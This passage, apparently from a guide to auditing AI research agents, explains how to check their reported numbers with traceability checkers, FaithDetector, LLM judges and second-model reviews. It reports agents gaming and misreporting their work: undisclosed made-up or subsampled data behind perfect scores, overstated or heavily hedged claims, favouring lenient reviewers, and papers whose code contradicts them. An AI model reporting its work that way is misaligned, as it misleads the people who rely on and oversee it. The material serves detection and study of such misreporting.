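Claims that use words such as "because" and "handles" need their own evidence, since a higher score does not show what caused it. To support the claim about long emails, the assistant could compare the two methods on long and short emails separately. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a position paper by Eulig (2026), *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, as warning that research agents may defend explanations their own data contradict. A reader who checks only whether the answer is right would miss this and might rely on the explanation when designing the next experiment.

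Untested claims seem to be common in agents' reasoning. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study with more than 25,000 runs in which about half of the reasoning traces analysed contained them, though the study used older models. An untested claim is also less serious in an agent's working notes, because a researcher has to guess before testing anything, than in its summary, where a reader would take the guess for a finding.

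Some claims in a summary can't be supported by any experiment. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports that the phrase "first ever comprehensive assessment" appeared in drafts whose results were statistically invalid. Showing that a study is the first of its kind requires a search of earlier work. Even in the one project that led to an accepted paper, people had to tone down overoptimistic claims during the writing.

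### Perfect scores and zero errors

A perfect result should make a reader suspicious, because outside very simple tasks it usually points to a fault. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports that the agents described a mean absolute error of exactly zero as "successful hypothesis validation". Mean absolute error is the average distance between a program's predictions and the correct values, so zero means that every prediction was exactly right. The agents gave the same description to results from dummy reward signals, which are placeholder values that measure nothing.

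The developers suspect sycophancy but did not test that explanation. They tried only four research ideas, using Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code, and observed these failures without counting them.

In the Carnegie Mellon study, Luo and colleagues secretly mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so even a program that had learned the hidden rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%. Any score well above that was suspect. In 20 runs, AI Scientist v2 reported 100% three times and 97.48% once. In these runs, it had used a smaller sample of the data or made up its own, and it sometimes left this out of its papers. It had not trained on the test data.

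Most readers don't have such an exact ceiling, but they can often estimate one. If two people sort the user's emails by hand and agree on only 90% of them, a classifier that matches one person's labels 99% of the time needs an explanation. Some test emails may also be in the training data, or the topic may appear in a subject line that future emails will not have. The program may be comparing the correct topics with themselves instead of with the classifier's predictions. "Zero errors" may mean the program loaded no emails.

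A very poor baseline is also suspicious, because it makes any new method look good. In one project, the six-agent system's baseline scored 95% below established results, but the system went on to test its hypothesis. Its developers considered any comparison with that baseline meaningless. Checking the baseline against a published score takes a few minutes and would reveal such a problem.

### The strongest contrary reading

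Finally, the user can ask the assistant to argue against its own conclusion:

```
Give the strongest case that these results do not show an improvement.
For each point, name the file and the figure that support it.
```

For the email experiment, a good answer would mention that the interval includes zero, that the comparison uses one seed and that another run crashed. The second line of the request matters because an assistant can object to any result, even a sound one, and without a file and a figure the user cannot tell a real weakness from an objection written to satisfy the request.

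Some evidence suggests that critical AI reviews find real problems. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, along with six days and $3,000 for using the model. The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers. The reviews identified many of the problems that the original papers' human authors later raised when they graded the results.

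After the problems were found, the agents mostly added caveats to their existing findings instead of fixing the problems, and the human authors rejected both papers. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient review tool and cited it in their final reports. One human reviewer called the writing "heavily hedged", to the point of hiding what the agents had done. A user should therefore ask what the assistant changed after a criticism, because adding a caveat does not make the experiment any stronger.

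The same study shows that agents do not always inflate their results. The agents proposed research directions close to those of the original authors, then rejected their own hypotheses. They gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours and presented negative results instead of a marketable success. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems overall. The study cannot show how often agents behave this way, because it covered only two questions and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Still, a reader should not assume that every error in a summary favours the new method.

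The agents also overstated their negative results. Kirgis and colleagues found that the experiments were *underpowered*, with too little data to detect an effect that might well exist, yet the agents presented the results as substantive findings. To catch this kind of overstatement, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes a prompt for checking whether an agent has dismissed a whole class of methods because of one run.

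The email user could make the same mistake by reading the interval from −2.5 to +8.5 as proof that the new method makes no difference. The interval includes a gain of 8 points, which would be well worth having. To conclude that the two methods are equally accurate to within one point, the user would need an interval no wider than −1 to +1, which would take about 15,000 test emails by the independent calculation.

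## Checking reported numbers automatically

Tracing every number in a long paper by hand can take many hours, which is a reason to automate the check. The simplest program searches the run records for each number in the summary.

### Searching for the value

The search has to allow for rounding, because a summary may say 84.3% where the file says 0.84312. Alfaqeeh and colleagues count an entry in the files as a match if it rounds to the reported number:

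```
|entry − reported| ≤ 0.5 × 10^(−d)
```

Here *d* is the number of decimal places in the reported number. For a percentage, the program also tries the entry multiplied by 100. For 84.3%, *d* is 1, so any entry from 84.25 to 84.35 or from 0.8425 to 0.8435 matches.

The researchers tried this search on the 211 claims they had traced by hand. It accepted all 158 traceable claims, but also 50 of the 53 unsupported ones. In the two test samples, it accepted 95% and 87% of the unsupported claims. It also accepted 88% of the values the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

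Large result files make such matches almost inevitable. Suppose the email program logs its validation accuracy 500 times during training, to three decimal places, and the values are spread evenly from 0.700 to 0.799. There are 100 possible values in that range, so the chance that a particular one never appears is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. If an assistant invented an accuracy in that range, the search would almost certainly find a match.

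In the email example, the search would accept the incorrect 76.1% and reject the correct gain of 2.3 percentage points, because only 76.1% appears in a file.

A checker can avoid some of these errors by searching only the entries for the same experimental condition, as Liu and colleagues do in AutoResearchClaw. This works only if the records label each condition clearly and the paper names the right one.

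### Matching the words as well as the value

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the words around it in the files. It gives the same result each time it checks the same paper and files because it doesn't use a language model.

The checker first collects the claims. It reads the paper's LaTeX source, replaces macros with their numbers and removes the bibliography. It then takes every number that has at least two significant digits and a decimal point, percent sign or exponent. It saves the surrounding 160 characters for each number in a sentence, and the row label, column heading and caption for each number in a table.

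Next, the checker collects evidence from result files, logs and plain-text output. It ignores code, the agent's notes and any copy of the paper. An early version accidentally included text from the finished papers, so a claim could have served as its own evidence. The researchers noticed this only while labelling claims.

Each number in the files also comes with some words, such as its JSON keys, its column heading or the rest of its line in a log. The checker sets aside bulk data, such as CSV files with more than 200 rows, because papers rarely take a summary result from them. For every remaining entry that matches the reported value, it calculates a score:

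```
score = shared / (sqrt(combined) × sqrt(claim))
```

"Shared" is the number of distinct words in both places, "combined" is the number in either, and "claim" is the number in the text around the claim. Common words such as "the" do not count. The checker keeps the entry with the highest score.

Suppose an email paper gives the new method's test accuracy as 74.2%, and the words around the figure are "new", "method", "test" and "accuracy". If the matching log entry has the words "new", "seed1", "test" and "accuracy", the two sets share three words and contain five distinct words between them, so the score is 3 / (√5 × √4) = 0.67. Dividing by the square root of the number of distinct words lowers the score of long log lines that share a few words with almost everything.

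A high score can still be a coincidence if the files contain many similar numbers under similar names. The checker therefore repeats the calculation for ten *decoys*, which are copies of the claim with slightly different values. It changes the last decimal place by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 in each direction, so the decoys for 0.4583 run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It then calculates a p-value from the claim's rank among them:

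```
p = (1 + number of decoys scoring at least as high) / 11
```

If every decoy scores lower than the real claim, p is 1/11, or about 0.09. If one decoy ties with it, p is 2/11, or about 0.18. The checker uses both results to reach one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Certified | The score is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1 |
| Unattributed | An entry has the value, but the score or p-value fails |
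| Untraced | No entry outside the bulk data has the value |

Two claims from the benchmark papers illustrate the difference. One was that half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. Two entries matched, and the better one was 0.87487 under the key `half_chain_entropy_bits`. It scored 0.38 and no decoy scored as high, so the checker certified the claim. The other claim was the encoder result of 0.1000. The best of its 24 matches was the configuration setting, which scored 0.11, just below the threshold, so the checker left the claim unattributed. Human labellers marked the first claim as traceable and the second as having a wrong source.

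The checker can still certify a misattributed number. The email summary falsely reports 76.1% as test accuracy, but the number matches a log entry for validation accuracy. That entry's words might be "new", "seed3", "validation", "accuracy" and "step", which gives a score of 0.38, well above the threshold. If the log contains only the final validation accuracy, no decoy will match and the checker will certify the false claim. Nearby values from earlier steps, such as 0.759, would prevent this because a decoy would tie with the claim.

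### What each part of the checker adds

Of the 85 hand-labelled claims that the checker certified, 78 were traceable, a precision of 92% (95% interval 84% to 97%). The researchers fixed the thresholds before labelling anything, so they could not have adjusted them to fit the labels. In eight papers they set aside for a final test, 27 of 29 certified claims were traceable.

The checker's recall is much lower. It certified about a third of the traceable claims (34% in the final test and 39% in the earlier sample), after adjusting for how the researchers chose the claims. The next table shows how each part affects the results on all 211 claims. Recall is higher in the table because the sample deliberately included many certified claims.

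| Rule | Claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Deliberately wrong values accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere | 208 | 76% | 100% | 87% |
| Value appears outside bulk data | 206 | 77% | 100% | 72% |
| Value and word score | 103 | 92% | 60% | 19% |
| Value and decoy test | 120 | 87% | 66% | 4% |
| Value, word score and decoy test | 85 | 92% | 49% | 1% |

The word score removes most misattributed numbers. Adding the decoy test reduces the acceptance of deliberately wrong values from 19% to 1%, but it does not improve precision on the hand-labelled claims and lowers recall somewhat. The decoys are worth keeping if a user suspects invented numbers, but a user worried only about mix-ups between runs could leave them out.

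The researchers also examined 37 traceable claims that the checker had missed. In 13 cases, it found the right entry but the score was slightly too low, usually because the sentence contained several numbers and many unrelated words. In 6, neighbouring values had equally good names. In the other 18, a different entry, often a log line or one with a vague key, scored higher. Better keys and shorter sentences would therefore probably raise the checker's recall.

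Replacing the word score with a language model's measure of similarity in meaning made the checker worse. With the threshold set for the same precision, it certified 21 claims instead of 57. This is probably because keys that look similar, such as `rel_l2_std` and `rel_l2_mean`, can describe different quantities.

### Why "not certified" does not mean false

Suppose a paper contains 100 numerical claims and the checker performs as it did in the final test. It would certify 23% of them, 95% of the certified claims would be traceable, and so would 57% of the rest:

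| | Traceable | Not traceable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 22 | 1 | 23 |
| Not certified | 44 | 33 | 77 |

A reader who rejected all 77 uncertified claims would discard 44 supported numbers along with 33 unsupported ones. These rates come from only 60 claims, so they could be quite different for other papers. In the earlier sample, an even larger share of the uncertified claims (72%) was traceable.

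The checker is therefore useful mainly for reducing the number of claims that a person has to trace.

### Adding a language model

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave the claims to Claude Opus 5.5, along with the labelling guide, surrounding text and three candidate entries that the human labellers had seen. The model found 95% of the traceable claims, far more than the checker. But it accepted 19 of the 47 claims with a wrong source, while the checker accepted only 7 of the 53 unsupported claims of any kind.

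For 129 of the claims, which the researchers had not used to tune any method, the published totals show how often the two methods agreed:

| Checker | Language model | Claims | Actually traceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | Traceable | 52 | 51 |
| Not certified | Traceable | 50 | 40 |
| Certified | Not traceable | 5 | 0 |
| Not certified | Not traceable | 22 | 3 |

When both methods accepted a claim, it was almost always right. All five claims that the checker certified and the model rejected were wrong, although five is a very small sample. The researchers suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using the model to sort the rest for human review. Showing the model the certified claims also seems worthwhile, since it caught five of the checker's six mistakes in the table.

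The checker finds the three candidate entries, and the model cannot use the right entry if it is not among them.

### Differences between agents

The researchers then ran the checker on the papers from *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark in which nine agents wrote follow-up studies. The checker produced results for 99 of the 135 papers. Most of the others had result files too large for the researchers' storage or time limits.

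| Agent | Papers checked | Claims per paper | Average share certified | Number criteria failed, according to the benchmark's judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 28 | 76% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 104 | 63% | 8% |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 130 | 17% | 58% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 159 | 17% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 151 | 14% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14 | 236 | 12% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 140 | 9% | 53% |
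| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 104 | 8% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 | 179 | 8% | 56% |

The two OpenAI agents are far ahead in the table. However, the checker misses most traceable claims, and 99% of the values in Claude Opus 5.5's papers appeared somewhere in the files, so the table does not show that 86% of that model's numbers were wrong.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that the gap reflects how traceable the numbers are, not how easily the checker can read each agent's files. Among claims labelled traceable by hand, the checker certified 50% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 49% for the other agents. This evidence is weak because they chose about 40% of the labelled claims in each paper from those the checker had certified, which would push the figure towards the same value for every agent.

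The table suggests that recall varies between agents. If the checker certified 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's claims with a precision of about 92%, then at least 58% of all that agent's claims were both certified and traceable. The checker's recall for GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore at least 58%, compared with about a third overall. Some of the gap between agents probably comes from how they name results and write sentences. The number of claims per paper cannot explain all of it, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 had the same average.

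### Checking a whole work report

The checker handles only numbers in papers. Yang and colleagues' *FaithDetector* looks for any false or unsupported claim in a coding assistant's report. It gives GPT-6 Astra the report and the transcript up to that point, with instructions based on the kinds of misreporting the researchers found in real conversations. The model lists the claims, compares each with the transcript and returns a verdict with the relevant evidence.

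The researchers compared it with a plain prompt that asked the same model, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They used 2,356 claims from 409 reports that they had already labelled. The published rates imply these counts:

| | FaithDetector | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
| F1 for unfaithful claims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
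| F1 for faithful claims | 97.21% | 92.93% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

*F1* combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. *Macro-F1* is the average of the F1 for unfaithful claims and the F1 for faithful ones. It is more informative than the share of correct verdicts because most claims were faithful. A program that never flagged a claim as unfaithful would judge 79% of the claims correctly, but its macro-F1 would be only 44%.

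In one report, an assistant claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls, but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector detected the mismatch and the plain prompt did not. In another report, an assistant said installing a project's software had created a certain file. FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked for the file afterwards, but the researchers accepted it because the install command normally creates that file.

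These results are promising, but FaithDetector's developers also labelled the claims, and they acknowledge that the labels and the detector may share errors. They left out claims they could not settle from the records, which are likely to be the hardest ones. The plain prompt lacked both the list of error types and a required answer format, so it is unclear from the comparison which of the two helped. All the reports came from public software projects, and nobody has tested FaithDetector on summaries of research experiments.

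### Different judges, different pass rates

An LLM judge can grade a whole paper, but the pass rate may depend heavily on which model is the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 papers from *Into the Unknown* with the same instructions and criteria, but replaced GPT-6 Astra with Claude Opus 5.5. The number of passes rose from 6 to 12, because the second judge passed seven papers that the first had failed and failed one that the first had passed.

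Each judge was very consistent when it graded the same paper again, so these disagreements were not mostly random. But a consistent judge can still be wrong, and the researchers did not have experts settle the disagreements, so we don't know which judge was more accurate.

| Agents | Papers | Criteria failed, GPT-6 Astra judging | Criteria failed, Claude Opus 5.5 judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
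| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, as it would be if it favoured its own company's models. But the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the two judges also ran in different software with different access to files. Both judges ranked the three groups in the same order, so OpenAI's lead does not seem to come only from having an OpenAI model as the judge.

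### Reviews with the code and logs

A judge's access to the experiment files also matters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three coding agents write 117 computer science papers. An AI reviewer scored each paper from its text alone. The three agents then reviewed all the papers with read-only access to the code, logs and results. They were told to compare every number in the tables with the results file and to reject any paper whose numbers did not match.

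| Agent that wrote the papers | Average score, text only | Average score, with code and logs | Papers that did not match their files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% |

Both scores range from 0 to 10. The last column comes from the researchers' own inspection and includes false descriptions of the method or settings as well as wrong numbers.

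The scores fell for all three agents, and Claude Code's lead over Codex almost disappeared. But access to the files may not have caused the whole drop, because the second set of reviews also used different reviewers and stricter instructions. Codex's average fell by 0.42 points even though few of its papers had mismatches. Claude Code and Kimi Code fell by almost the same amount (0.85 and 0.86), although mismatches were more than twice as common in Kimi Code's papers. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of mismatches, and a user would learn more by asking the reviewer to list them.

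The text-only reviewer also had trouble telling good papers from bad ones. The researchers tested it on 200 human-written papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. Human reviewers had scored the accepted papers an average of 1.52 points higher than the rejected ones, but the AI reviewer scored them only 0.25 points higher.

### Asking a second model

Some users ask another model to review an assistant's work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 outputs from Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. One review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), compared with 64 (42.7%) for two reviews by Claude in new sessions.

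Run separately, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. The two models found partly different errors, but neither found the other 65.

The advantage may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found almost as many errors as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better overall than Claude reviewing its own work in a new session. Only about 30% of the findings by Claude and GPT-5.4 matched a planted error, though some of the others may also have been real problems.

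The main comparison may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. A program judged whether each review had found the planted errors, partly by matching words against descriptions in Korean, but two thirds of Claude's reviews were in English. The comparison also used one of the most favourable pairs of reviews, and other mixed pairs found as few as 44.7% of the errors.

Song (2026) reports in *Cross-Context Review* that a second review by the same model worked better in a new session (an F1 of 28.6%) than in the conversation that had produced the work (21.7%). A single review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, which was not significantly worse than a new session. Asking the assistant to "check again" in the same chat therefore seems to help little.

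### Combining a script, a model and a person

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) distinguishes between a claim, the check someone ran on it, and the tool's verdict. A verdict can be correct even when the tool checked something other than the claim, as when a script finds a reported 76.1% in the wrong log.

A user can reduce this risk by combining several checks in this order:

1. Run a script on the numbers. If the assistant supplied a file and key for each figure, the script should look up that exact entry. Otherwise, it can use a checker like the one described above. This leaves whole numbers, statements without numbers and the honesty of the records unchecked.

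2. Give a capable model every numerical claim with its candidate entries, including the claims that the script accepted. The model should work in a new session and quote the entry that supports each verdict. It will still accept some numbers from the wrong run.

3. Trace the claims that the model rejects by hand. In the sample of 129 claims, this would have meant checking 27 claims and would have found 24 of the 35 unsupported ones. Checking the 50 that only the model accepted would have found another 10. The person should also trace every number that affects a decision, whatever the script and model concluded. This can confirm where a number came from, but not that the program measured it properly.

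4. Have a model compare the other claims with the transcript, as FaithDetector does, and check its alarms by hand. It will miss some false claims, and it cannot detect one if the transcript is incomplete or the assistant has altered it.

5. Read the evaluation code and then run it again for the most important results. A person has to judge whether the experiment supports the conclusion, because neither a matching number nor a successful run can settle that.

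Auditors need to read the code as well as run it. *Beyond the Text* reports a manual audit of 96 projects by AI agents, 33 of which reproduced their reported results. In eight of those 33, the code did not match the claims in the project's paper. One paper credited its improvement to a particular way of adding information to the data, but the code used a different method. Rerunning the code did not reveal these eight mismatches because it produced the expected numbers, but ReAgent, the study's auditing system, found seven of them by reading the code.
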